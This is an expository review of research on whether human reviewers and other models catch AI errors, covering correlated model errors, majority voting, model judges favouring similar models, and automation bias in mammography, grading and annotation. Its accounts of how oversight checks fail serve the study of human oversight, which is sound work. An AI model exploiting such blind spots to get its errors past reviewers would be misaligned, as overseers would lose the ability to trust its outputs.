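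Assistance did less damage in that study. On the items where GPT-5-mini was least confident, showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17 points when its suggestion was right and by 5 points when it was wrong, though the 5-point change was too small to distinguish from chance. Unaided people were right on only 28% of these items, so they had fewer correct judgements to lose.

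### Fact-checking with and without a verdict

Choosing by confidence can work. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and a program check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The program searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times for each sentence, and its confidence was the share of usable attempts that reached the most common verdict.

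The program was right on 87.7% of sentences, and a majority vote of unaided raters was right on 80.6%. On the 280 sentences where the program's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time and the raters 71.3%. Using the raters' answer on those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

From these figures, on the other 1,638 sentences the program was right about 92% of the time and the raters about 82%. Sentences that made the program unsure were therefore harder for people too, but its accuracy fell by 32 points and theirs by only 11. This difference is what made the method work. It was absent or too small in most of the tasks that Shi and colleagues tested. (The gain may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences.)

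They then varied what raters saw, using separate groups of about 70 people. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, unaided individuals were wrong on 38.5% of the sentences the program got wrong and 28.7% of those it got right. The gap is only about 10 points, perhaps because choosing low-confidence sentences leaves out most of the easy ones.

Raters who saw the program's search results and quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict, were wrong on 36.0% of the sentences the program got wrong and 20.7% of those it got right. The gap widened to 15 points entirely because people made fewer errors where the program was right. Adding the program's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy on those sentences further, to 86%, but made people significantly less accurate than unaided raters where the program was wrong. These two effects roughly cancelled out, and only the evidence without the verdict improved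 overall accuracy by a statistically significant amount.

In a further experiment, the researchers used a majority vote of people who had seen the evidence, and overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. Some of this gain may be due to practice, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again. Practice certainly mattered by the time the researchers returned to the same pool of raters. Unaided individuals were then right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first experiment. Seeing the evidence no longer helped them on the low-confidence sentences, and seeing everything, including the verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. An organisation that tested such a tool on new staff might therefore get a different result if it repeated the test a few months later.

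### Questions that are easy or hard for both

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) examined more directly than these studies whether models fail on the questions people find hardest. It found that questions people considered easy tended to be easy for models too, but that models made errors even on the easiest ones. Newer models also declined fewer questions and more often gave plausible wrong answers, which people checking them often missed.

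Those models are now several generations old. More recently, *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) describes an attempt to remove mislabelled and badly written questions from well-known tests of simple tasks. Almost every model still made genuine mistakes on almost every cleaned test, and these are the errors that a human check should catch most easily. But on most of the original tests, faulty questions or labels had caused most of the apparent errors. In one test, the average number of errors per model fell from 18.8 to 4.3 after cleaning. A study of human review that used that test's original version would have compared people mainly with a faulty answer key.

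*The Shared Word* (van Noord and Voors, 2026) is a small study that compares people with language models on hard Dutch puzzles, in which three clues lead to a single word. For example, *advocaat* is a football coach's surname, a drink similar to eggnog, and the Dutch for lawyer. Three native speakers attempted each of 200 puzzles, and individual scores on the full set were 49.5% and 61%. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, solved 88.8%.

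All three people failed on 43 of the puzzles. Sol solved 72.5% of these, which implies that it solved about 93% of the others. All three people failed on roughly half of the puzzles that Sol got wrong, compared with 18% of those it got right. So even a model that is much better than people at a task can make a disproportionate share of its errors on items that people find hard. The size of the effect is uncertain because Sol made only about 22 errors. The volunteers also had no special reason to persist, so some of their failures may only mean that they gave up.

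### Students' wrong answers

Exam questions can show whether people and models also make the same mistake. Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, collected 3,202 multiple-choice questions in subjects from mathematics to the humanities. Each had four options and answers from at least 50 students, who were right 60.5% of the time on average. The researchers gave the questions to Llama and Qwen models ranging from very small to fairly large.

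When a model chose a wrong option by its letter, it chose the students' most common wrong answer between 49% and 59% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. The largest model made far fewer errors than the smallest (435 compared with 1,781), but its errors matched the students' most common wrong answer only slightly more often (59% compared with 52%).

How the researchers asked the question mattered more than the size of the model. When they dropped the letter format and scored how likely each model was to produce the text of each option, without showing it the alternatives, it matched the students' most common error only 39% to 44% of the time. Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk suggest that the letter format is closer to what students do, because students compare the options. Some options may also look tempting only beside the others, in which case part of the similarity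 between the models' errors and the students' comes from how teachers write wrong answers.

Students are divided among the wrong options, so a model that picks the most popular wrong option 59% of the time gives the same wrong answer as a particular student less often than that. In an example from the paper, 30% of students choose one wrong option, 20% another and 15% the third, so 46% of the students who get the question wrong pick the most popular error. If the largest model's errors were spread over the three options at its usual rates, it would match a randomly chosen student who was also wrong about 39% of the time. Two such students would match each other 36% of the time, and chance would give 33%.

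On a question like this, when the student and the model are both wrong, they would visibly disagree more than half the time. They would disagree less often on questions with one especially tempting wrong answer. The paper doesn't compare the models' error rates on questions that students found easy and hard, so it shows that their wrong answers tend to coincide, but not how often students and models get the same questions wrong.

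## When several models are wrong on the same item

In most of the comparisons so far, people made more mistakes on the items that a model got wrong. If the items that models get wrong are also hard for people, human error should be even more likely when a second model fails too, as it was for same-person photographs in the face-matching study. But models can also fail together because of a fault that people don't share. For example, they may all have learned the same false claim from the web, or have no information about a law passed last month. In such cases, the fact that many models fail is no reason to expect a person to fail.

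In an invented example, 75% of items are easy, and people and models each err on 5% of them. Another 20% are hard, and everyone errs on 50% of them. The last 5% are blind spots, which each model gets wrong 95% of the time and people only 5%. On any one item, people and models err independently of one another. People's overall error rate is 14%. It is 29% on items that one model gets wrong, 28% where two models are wrong, 22% where three are wrong and only 5% where ten are wrong. Ten models rarely all fail on an item that each has an even chance of getting right, so an item that all ten get wrong is almost certainly a blind spot. Without the blind spots, the human error rate would rise towards 50% as more models failed. Predicting human error from the number of failing models therefore requires knowing why they fail together.

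### How often failing models give the same answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On Helm, a public leaderboard with 71 models, the average pair agreed on 60% of these questions, compared with 33% for random choice among the wrong options. On a public leaderboard run by the company HuggingFace, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the average pair agreed on 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

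On the HuggingFace questions, models from the same developer agreed about 7 percentage points more often, and models with the same basic architecture about 8 points more often. Accurate models also agreed more often than inaccurate ones, even after the researchers accounted for developer and architecture. On Helm, a Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking them. Buying models from two companies therefore doesn't guarantee that their mistakes will differ.

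Some of this agreement may come from faulty answer keys. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, looked at 37 models' answers to MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test with more than 12,000 questions. All 37 answered 160 of them incorrectly. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same "wrong" option, and for six of these, the answer key was mistaken or more than one option was correct. A well-informed person would probably be marked wrong on these questions too. Bradley considers such cases exceptional, and the models' answers to most of the 160 questions were more divided. Still, checking the key becomes more worthwhile as more of a large group of models agree on the same "wrong" answer.

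Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combine two questions in a single score: whether models fail on the same items, and whether they give the same wrong answers. They call it Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA. A language model assigns a probability to each option. For each question, one multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to the same option and adds up these products over all the options. The result is the chance that the models would give the same answer if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. The average over all questions is the observed agreement. If a and b are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option, and every question has k options, then

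expected agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) / (k − 1)

CAPA then corrects the observed agreement for chance with the same formula as error consistency.

Suppose two models answer 1,000 four-option questions with complete confidence. Each gets 200 wrong, including 100 that both get wrong. Error consistency, which depends only on whether each answer is right or wrong, is 0.375. If the models give the same wrong answer on all 100 questions they both miss, CAPA is 0.42. If they do so on 60, it is 0.31, and if they never do, it is 0.13. CAPA is above zero even in the last case because the models fail on the same questions more often than chance predicts. For yes/no questions answered with complete confidence, CAPA and error consistency are identical.

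Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. CAPA rose with accuracy on both tests. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they doubt that question difficulty explains the trend. But the formula for expected agreement treats all questions as equally hard, so every CAPA score still includes some agreement that comes from shared difficulty. The evidence also overlaps with that of Kim and colleagues, because both teams used answers from the same HuggingFace leaderboard. The models are now several generations old.

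### Fifteen models vote on Colombian law

If models tend to make the same mistakes, taking a vote among them will correct fewer errors. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, none of which could search the web. On average, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. (This figure depends partly on how one treats questions that a single model missed, since a lone model always agrees with itself.)

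A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with about 75% for the average model and 90.5% for the best one, Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the models' errors had been independent, a majority vote of 15 models with the same average accuracy would have been right about 98% of the time.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but with four options per question, 15 random guesses would include at least one correct answer 98.7% of the time. The figure is therefore weak evidence for Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that the models collectively know the answer even though voting can't recover it.

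The questions that nearly every model missed include both kinds of shared failure. Two asked about a government resolution that the researchers hadn't supplied, and another depended on a court ruling issued after the models' training data ended. A lawyer who had these documents could probably answer all three. Another question was ambiguous, one concerned a disputed point of doctrine, and one had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)", and people would struggle with those too. Models also failed on two questions whose correct answer was "both" or "none". It is hard to guess whether people would make that mistake, and the study had no human answers to compare.

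### How much does shared difficulty explain?

An *item-response model* gives each item a difficulty and each judge an ability, and calculates the chance of error from these two numbers alone. Researchers can therefore use it to estimate how many joint errors to expect if some items are just harder than others. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) used one to study language models' judgements about players of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. Each player followed one of two hidden conventions for reading hints. The language models read the opening rounds of 250 games and inferred each player's convention. The researchers asked each language model four times and calculated how often three copies of it would all be wrong about the same player.

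All three copies of Claude Opus 5.5, the most accurate of the five models, were wrong on the same item 18.6 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Differences in item difficulty accounted for a factor of about 11.2. The remaining factor of 1.66 was specific to Opus, whose copies shared more mistakes than difficulty predicted. For GPT-5.4-mini, the least accurate model, difficulty explained all of the excess.

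This made extra copies of the better model less useful as a check. Among players who had received a hint, and about whom the models therefore had some evidence, the error rate fell from 32% for GPT-5.4-mini to 11% for Opus. The chance that all three copies were wrong fell only from 16% to 9%. If errors were independent, it would have fallen from 3.4% to 0.15%. Beaumaster and Schrater convert these figures into an effective number of independent judges:

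effective number = ln(chance that all are wrong) / ln(error rate of one)

Three copies of GPT-5.4-mini are equivalent to 1.64 independent judges, and three copies of Opus are equivalent to 1.11. Using a different Claude model for each judge removed the extra shared errors specific to a single model, but all three judges were still wrong on the same 12% of players. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been under 2%.

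Those players were not necessarily hard for people. The item-response model estimated difficulty only from the language models' answers, so anything that misled all of them counted as difficulty. About a quarter of the players had received no hint, so there was nothing to reason from, and the language models mostly chose whichever convention the instructions listed first. Players who followed the other convention therefore seemed very hard, but a person guessing at random would have gotten about half of them right. Human answers to the same items are needed to tell general difficulty from a habit that the language models share.

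People also tend to be wrong on the same items. In the same paper, Beaumaster and Schrater analysed existing data in which many people had labelled tiny photographs, judged the emotions in video clips or forecast world events. Three people were all wrong about a photograph 39 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent, and 2.7 times as often for the clips and the forecasts. Pairs of teammates who could see each other's forecasts were both wrong about 15% more often than pairs from different teams. Pairs who had only received the same training shared no extra errors.

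### Mistakes that only one model makes

Models overlap less in their most serious mistakes when they translate Pali, an ancient language of Buddhist scripture. In *From Outliers to Errors*, Metzger, Phophichit and Dhammahaso (2026) had four models translate 1,700 passages and picked out the 1,203 translations that differed most from three published human versions. A panel of three other language models checked these translations and found major errors, ones that would mislead a reader about the meaning, in translations of 150 passages. On 132 of these passages, only one model made a major error. Two models did so on 17 passages, three on one passage, and all four on none.

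Grok 4.3 made 116 of the 169 major errors, often by leaving out part of the text. The other models usually avoided these mistakes, so most of the major errors can't be due to passages that every translator gets wrong. A person could catch many of Grok's errors by comparing lengths.

Most errors in this audit were specific to one model, but the models' errors still coincided several times as often as chance predicts. Given how many major errors each model made, we would expect about 4 cases of two models both failing on the same passage if their errors were independent. The audit found 20, counting the passage on which three models failed as three pairs. The true number may be higher, because the panel never judged 322 of the 600 translations of those 150 passages. The panel was also fairly unreliable. In a test against one researcher's own judgements, it found two thirds of the major errors,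 and a third of the errors it called major were not.

### People and four models judge fake evidence

Most of these studies compare models only with each other. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, asked people and models to judge the same images. They collected 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in civil disputes, such as dented cars and spoiled food, and made six fake versions of each, one with each of six image generators. Four models judged all 1,400 images, and 136 untrained people each judged ten real and ten fake ones.

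The researchers calculated how strongly the judges' correct and incorrect answers were correlated across images. The correlation was 0.66 to 0.84 between any two models and 0.26 to 0.34 between people and any one model. All four models missed the same 38.8% of the fakes, compared with an expected 9.9% if their errors had been independent.

A correlation of about 0.3 between human and model errors can matter a good deal to a reviewer, although Tan and colleagues describe the errors as largely uncorrelated. People were right and most models wrong on 18.8% of the images, people were wrong and most models right on 10.4%, and both were wrong on 15.2%. If both were right on the rest (the paper doesn't explain how it treated ties), people were wrong on about 45% of the images that most models got wrong and 16% of the others, a gap of 29 points.

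The contrast between the two sets of correlations may also exaggerate how different people are from models. The human result for each image comes from fewer than three judgements on average, made by different people, and chance variation in so few answers lowers any correlation. The paper doesn't report how well the errors of one group of people predict those of another, which would show how much of the contrast comes from this variation.

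Part of the models' joint failure looks like a fault that people don't share. None of the models called a real photograph fake, while people did so 36% of the time. The models apparently needed very strong evidence to call an image fake. When the researchers used the models' stated confidence to rank images by how fake they looked, three of the four models separated fakes from real photographs better than people did. A lower threshold for calling an image fake might therefore have prevented some of the joint failures. People also noticed things that the models missed. One fake showed burnt toast served beside fresh diced tomatoes. All four models confidently called it real, but one participant rejected it because nobody would serve burnt food that way.

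The image generator, however, made fakes easier or harder to detect for both people and models. People caught 93% of the fakes from the easiest generator and 49% of those from the hardest. The models caught 98% and 6%, respectively.

Direct figures for human error by number of failing models are scarce. Tan and colleagues don't report them, and the face-matching study had only two models. However, the detection rates that Tan and colleagues give for each generator allow a rough estimate. Suppose that, among fakes from the same generator, people and models all err independently of each other. The human error rates would then be:

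| Models that missed the fake | Estimated share of fakes that people miss |
|---|---|
| None | 11% |
| One | 20% |
| Two | 39% |
| Three | 46% |
| Four | 49% |

The second failing model adds 19 points, the third 7 and the fourth 3, which is the levelling off one would expect if shared difficulty were the main cause. The estimate assumes that fakes from the same generator are all equally hard, though there must be some differences. Under that assumption, all four models would miss only about 29% of the fakes, but they actually miss 38.8%. The human error rate in the bottom row should be higher than 49% if the remaining joint failures come from images that are also hard for people, but it could be lower if they come from weaknesses specific to the models.

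### Agreement among models as a check

Comparing different models finds more errors than asking one model repeatedly. In *From Seeing to Reporting*, Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026) studied models that describe images or find the right place to click on a screen. Comparing the answers of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 with those of a second, cheaper model flagged 61% of GPT-6.1's misses, whereas asking GPT-6.1 again flagged only 17%. The comparison also flagged more items overall, which gives reviewers more to check.

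When two models disagree, someone still has to decide which is right. On 600 clicking tasks, a simple vote among three different models missed 12.3% of the targets, barely better than the 12.7% for three attempts by GPT-6.1. Another model can act as judge, but Goel and colleagues found that such judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. In one case, a Qwen model rated a smaller Qwen model as right 71% of the time and a Llama model as right 67% of the time, though the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions, 51% to 41%.

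A person would be most useful for catching the errors that remain when models agree. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, one person was a better check on a classifier than a second, more accurate classifier. But a person who makes different errors from the models may also make many of them. If an insurer received 1,000 real photographs and 1,000 fakes like those in the evidence study, all four models would accept every real photograph and about 388 of the fakes. If the estimate in the table is right, an untrained person who checked these 1,388 images would catch about 200 of the fakes but would also reject about 360 real photographs.

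Agreement among models can therefore replace a human check only on tasks where the models rarely agree on a wrong answer. To measure how often they do, an organisation has to take a random sample of the items on which its models agree and establish the correct answers using evidence that doesn't come from the models.

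## Experiments in which people see the machine's answer

Reviewers who see a machine's wrong answer before deciding may make mistakes they would have avoided on their own. The experiments with face pairs and safety questions found this among online participants. Other researchers have tested radiologists, teachers and nursing students, who know the kind of work they are checking. Only some of these experiments also had people judge the same items without the machine, which is necessary to separate the influence of its answers from the effect of items that are hard for both people and machines.

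### How a wrong output leads to a human error

*Computer Aided Detection*, a handbook chapter by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues on software that helps radiologists, describes two kinds of automation bias. A person makes an *error of commission* by following wrong advice, for example by calling a healthy woman back for tests because the software marked a harmless shadow. A person makes an *error of omission* by failing to act because the machine gave no warning, for example by sending a woman with cancer home because the software marked nothing.

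An omission can happen in several ways. A radiologist who expects the software to find problems may search the image less carefully. She may notice something ambiguous but dismiss it because the software didn't mark it. She may also be less inclined to recall a patient on her first look because she knows she will see the software's marks afterward. In that case the software changes her decision even if she doesn't revise it after seeing the marks.

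Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005), in *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*, watched professionals use such software and saw some of them treat a missing mark as a reason not to recall the patient. Marks influenced them too. One reader said of a difficult case that "without the prompt I'd probably let it go", but that she would probably recall the patient after seeing the prompt. The software's makers had intended the marks only to draw attention to an area, not to give an opinion on whether it was cancer. The researchers found no evidence that the professionals searched less carefully when using the software, though they consider it plausible.

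A reader has some reason to treat a missing mark as an all-clear. In the main trial of this software, 60 of the 180 cases (33%) were cancers. The software left between three and six of the cancers unmarked, along with 21 of the 120 normal cases, so an unmarked case had only a 12% to 22% chance of being a cancer. In ordinary screening, where cancer is much rarer, nearly every unmarked case would be normal. A reader who relies on missing marks will usually be right, but she will tend to miss the same cancers as the software.

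### Mammograms with and without a computer aid

The software, R2 ImageChecker, came into use in 1998 and is much older than the AI now used in screening. It placed about two marks, or prompts, on the average case, most of them false. The effects may therefore be larger or smaller with current systems. But the participants read mammograms for a living, and in one trial the same people read the same films with and without the aid.

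In that trial, Taylor and colleagues had 50 readers examine 180 cases twice, in random order and at least a week apart. They found no significant effect on *sensitivity*, the share of cancers that readers recalled for further tests, or on *specificity*, the share of normal cases that they didn't recall. Alberdi and colleagues then divided the cancers according to whether the aid had prompted the right place:

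| | Missed by unaided readers | Missed by aided readers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers the aid missed | 57% | 59% |
| Cancers the aid prompted correctly | 14% | 12% |
| Error gap | 43 points | 47 points |

The prompts account for only about 4 of the 47 points in the aided gap. The rest was there before readers saw any prompts, mostly because the cancers the aid missed were also harder for readers to detect. Someone who saw only the right-hand column could wrongly conclude that the aid's mistakes misled readers on a large scale. Neither change in the table is statistically significant on its own.

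The prompts did have some effect. Readers made opposite decisions about the same cancer in the two sessions about 14% of the time. When the aid had missed the cancer, the aided decision was the worse one in 89 of these pairs and the better one in 73. When the aid had prompted it correctly, the aided decision was worse in 113 pairs and better in 147. Alberdi and colleagues calculate that a difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. Their test treats every decision as independent, but the aid missed only 15 cancers and the same 50 readers judged all of them, so the evidence is weaker than the 3% figure suggests.

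The clearest effect was on normal cases where the aid placed no prompts. Readers wrongly recalled 15.5% of these without the aid and 9.7% with it. The lack of prompts correctly reassured them that the cases were normal. The trial included too few cancers without prompts to show how readers are affected when that reassurance is wrong.

To find out, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues ran another experiment, reported in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004). They assembled 60 cases, including 30 cancers. The aid had missed 20 of the cancers, placing no prompts on nine and prompting only the wrong places on the other 11. Twenty readers from the original trial saw the cases with the aid's prompts. The researchers didn't tell them that the aid would do much worse than before, and at least some of them didn't notice.

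These readers recalled only 52% of the cancers. The researchers couldn't tell whether the aid had misled the readers or the cancers were unusually hard, so they added an unplanned comparison in which 19 other readers saw the same films without prompts. Those readers recalled 68%.

| The aid's output | Cancers | Recalled by unaided readers | Recalled by aided readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct prompt | 10 | 90% | 81% |
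| Prompts only in the wrong places | 11 | 66% | 53% |
| No prompts | 9 | 46% | 21% |

Some cancers were again hard for both the readers and the aid. Unaided readers missed 43% of the cancers that the aid missed and 10% of those it prompted correctly. Six experienced readers later re-examined the films, and the researchers concluded from their comments that six of the cancers were probably impossible to see on a mammogram. Without these six, unaided readers recalled 73% of the remaining cancers and aided readers 61%, still a significant difference.

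How much of that difference the aid's mistakes caused is less certain. The aided readers also recalled fewer of the cancers that the aid had prompted *correctly*, and they wrongly recalled slightly fewer normal cases (10% compared with 14%). They seem to have been more reluctant to recall anyone. Since the researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, this reluctance may have nothing to do with the aid. (It is unlikely to reflect lower qualifications, since 12 of the 20 aided readers were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 unaided ones.)

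Comparing odds gives a rough way to separate the effect of a missing prompt from the aided group's general reluctance to recall. The odds of a recall were 2.1 times lower in the aided group for correctly prompted cancers, 1.7 times lower for cancers with prompts in the wrong places, and 3.2 times lower for cancers with no prompts. Only the unprompted cancers stand out, and their figure falls to 2.4 without the six that were probably invisible. The experiment is therefore suggestive but not strong evidence that a missing prompt causes people to miss cancers.

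Other experiments had similar results. The handbook chapter describes a study in which Taplin and colleagues (2006) had 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms both with and without an aid. With the aid, they recalled more of the visible cancers it marked, and fewer of those it didn't mark, than they did without it. The same radiologists read under both conditions, so differences between groups of radiologists can't explain the result.

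### What the average conceals

An average effect near zero can mean that people ignored the machine, or that it helped with some decisions and harmed others. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalyzed the trial of 50 readers and 180 films to find out which had happened.

They defined a cancer's difficulty as the share of unaided readers who missed it. They measured each reader's ability to tell cancers from normal cases as unaided sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so guessing scores 0 and perfect judgement scores 1. They then used a regression to estimate how the aid changed the chance of a correct decision for every combination of difficulty and ability, and grouped readers and cancers based on the pattern.

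The sensitivity of the 44 less discriminating readers rose by 1.6 percentage points with the aid on the 45 easier cancers. The sensitivity of the six most discriminating readers fell by 14.5 points with the aid on the 15 difficult cancers.

These changes have little effect on the average because the small gain applies to many more decisions than the large loss. The gain applies to 44 × 45 = 1,980 decisions and adds about 32 recalled cancers. The loss applies to 6 × 15 = 90 decisions and removes about 13. The net gain is 19 cancers in roughly 3,000 decisions, or 0.6 points, far too little for the original trial to detect. The same aid could do harm overall in a clinic with more expert readers or more difficult cases.

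There are two reasons to doubt the larger figure. The researchers chose the dividing lines after seeing where the effects were, and they call their analysis exploratory. They also picked out the six best readers by their scores in the unaided session. Some of those readers were probably lucky in that session and would have done worse in the other one with or without the aid. Unaided, the six recalled 40% of the difficult cancers and everyone else recalled 29%. With the aid, the six recalled about 26%. The drop could mean that the aid misled them or that their earlier advantage was mostly luck. Povyakalo and colleagues think luck is an unlikely explanation, because a reader's ability score was only weakly related to sensitivity. A comparison group that read the cases twice without the aid would have shown which explanation was right.

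The researchers also found no significant effect on the six readers when they looked separately at the cancers the aid had missed and those it had prompted correctly. Wrong prompts are therefore a plausible but unproven cause of the loss. The finding that many small gains and a few large losses can cancel out does not depend on these details.

### Teachers, nursing students and annotators

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to check a grade of 5 out of 10 that was always wrong. Some teachers saw a student who had answered four of five parts correctly and deserved an 8, and the rest saw one who had answered one part correctly and deserved a 2. The teachers could read in the materials which parts were correct and work out the fair grade by counting them. The researchers told half of the teachers that a colleague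 had given the grade and the other half that an AI system had.

When the grade they saw was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague gave grades that were an average of 1.4 points from the fair one, compared with 1.6 points for those who thought it came from an AI system. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label increased this gap by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the grade they saw was too generous, the label made no significant difference, and teachers' grades were almost two points from the fair one in both cases.

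The same student work appeared under both labels, so difficulty can't explain the effect of the label. But no group graded the work without seeing a suggested grade, so the experiment can't measure how far a suggested grade pulls teachers towards it, which may well be the larger effect. Teachers who thought a colleague had graded too harshly corrected only about half of a three-point mistake that they could have found by counting.

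Younger teachers and those with postgraduate degrees seemed to defer more to the harsh AI grade, but Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these comparisons. Their suggested explanation for the main result, that people take harshness in an AI system as a sign of competence, also needs caution. In their statistical analysis, this accounted for most of the effect, but they also report that teachers rated the AI grader as less able than the human one, even when the grade was harsh.

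In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) had 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses review ten patients' vital signs and test results and rate their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. As a control, they saw some patients' data without AI help. For others, they also saw the AI system's estimate of the chance that the patient would need emergency care, its notes on the relevant data, or both.

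Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that accurate AI predictions improved people's performance by 50% to 60% compared with no AI help, while the most misleading predictions reduced it by more than 100%. Performance here means how well people's concern matched the patients' condition, so these percentages can't be converted into error rates. But the fall is good evidence that the predictions influenced people, because the comparison is with unaided ratings. Notes that contradicted a wrong prediction did little to prevent the fall.

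Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran a larger experiment, with no group working without AI answers. They showed 2,784 online workers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI system had supposedly extracted, and the workers were asked whether it was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves so they could control the errors.

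People caught 82% of figures with a mistake such as two swapped digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that broke one of the task's rules about which emissions to count. These rules were hard to apply, and some of the errors people accepted probably reflect that difficulty rather than automation bias. For one table, the suggestion was right but recognising this required similar specialist knowledge, and only 21% of people judged it correctly. Most people rejected this correct suggestion, so they can't have been following the machine in that case.

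### Radiologists who underuse the AI system

People sometimes rely too little on a machine. In an experiment with professional radiologists, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) found that showing them AI predictions did not improve their performance on average, compared with cases read without predictions, while giving them more background about the patient did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as statistically independent of their own information, which amounts to ignoring that the same cases can be hard for both the radiologist and the AI.

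A reviewer who takes the model's agreement as an independent second opinion will be too confident in her answer, as the invented table of 1,000 items shows. If the questions are yes/no, an answer on which the person and the model agree is wrong 6.3% of the time (52 of 824 items). If their errors were independent, it would be wrong 2.6% of the time (20 of about 759). The reviewer will also be less likely to look again at the items on which both are wrong.

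This also means that a reviewer can be misled by the machine without trusting it too much overall. She may overrule it when it is right, and still feel reassured when it makes the same mistake she did.

### Do the gains outweigh the losses?

Some people object to this whole line of research on the ground that it dwells on the machine's failures. If an aid is usually right, it may prevent many more errors than it causes. Whether it does is a matter of arithmetic:

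change in accuracy = P(model right) × gain − P(model wrong) × loss

The gain is the rise in human accuracy on the items the model gets right, and the loss is the fall on those it gets wrong. Seeing the model's answers raises people's overall accuracy if the model's own accuracy is above loss / (gain + loss).

In the mammography trial, sensitivity rose by 1.6 points on the cancers that the aid prompted correctly and fell by 2.3 points on those it missed, so the aid had to prompt 59% of cancers correctly to break even. It prompted 75% correctly, so it helped very slightly, if these small changes are real. In the later set of cases, it prompted only a third correctly, and the same gain and loss would have lowered sensitivity by about a point. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggested answers to safety questions, it was right 65% of the time, below the break-even point of about 70%.

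So the objection is often correct. Many current systems are right far more than 70% of the time, and people who see their answers will usually make fewer errors in total. But a lower total doesn't show that the human check is working. Suppose a model is right on 99% of items. Unaided, a reviewer is right on 90% of the items the model gets right and 63% of those it gets wrong. After seeing the model's answers, she is right on 92% and 23%. Her overall accuracy has risen from 89.7% to 91.3%, so the aid would look like a success in a trial comparing aided with unaided staff. But the model alone would have been right 99% of the time. Her job was to catch its errors on the remaining 1%, and she now catches 23% of them instead of 63%.

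The formula also gives every error the same weight. A mammography aid that reduces unnecessary recalls but leads radiologists to miss a few cancers may lower the total number of errors and still leave patients worse off.

### Remedies that researchers have tried

The most obvious remedy is to have people judge before they see the machine's output. Readers in the mammography trial were told to examine the films in the normal way before looking at the prompts, but the prompts still affected some decisions. People in the face-matching experiment also answered first, and wrong suggestions still lowered their accuracy on hard pairs. Judging first therefore doesn't remove the machine's influence. It may reduce it, but neither study compared this order with the reverse. An organisation that records people's first answers can compare them with the final ones.

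Warnings don't reliably stop people from following a system's mistakes. The label on the mammography software told users not to abandon a suspicious finding just because the software hadn't marked it, but some readers did so anyway. The handbook chapter also describes laboratory experiments by Skitka and colleagues in which students monitored simulated flight instruments. The researchers told the students that the automated aid sometimes made mistakes and that the other instruments never did. Many still followed the aid when the instruments contradicted it, and they made more errors on those occasions than students working without an aid. These studies don't show whether the warnings prevented any errors.

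Beck and colleagues tested whether seeing the machine fail is more convincing than being told about it. They randomly made the first three suggestions either all wrong or all right, but this made no meaningful difference to how many errors annotators accepted in the next seven suggestions. Estévez Almenzar found that people relied less on poor systems after a short introduction to the systems' performance. Beck's annotators may have had to recognise the early errors for themselves, whereas an introduction can make errors obvious.

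Paying for accuracy didn't help either. Half of the annotators could earn a bonus for finishing in the most accurate 10%, but they did no better than the others. The bonus was only £0.75, and some of the errors may have been beyond people's knowledge however hard they tried.

The amount of work did matter. Some annotators only had to say that a figure was wrong, while others also had to enter the right one. Those with the extra work accepted more of the wrong suggestions, but they also changed fewer of the correct ones, so their overall accuracy was no worse. Because the researchers assigned this condition at random, the result is good evidence that organisations should make rejecting an answer as easy as accepting it.

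Annotators who were more sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall. The researchers measured this scepticism but didn't change it, so we can't conclude that an organisation can improve its reviewers by making them sceptical.

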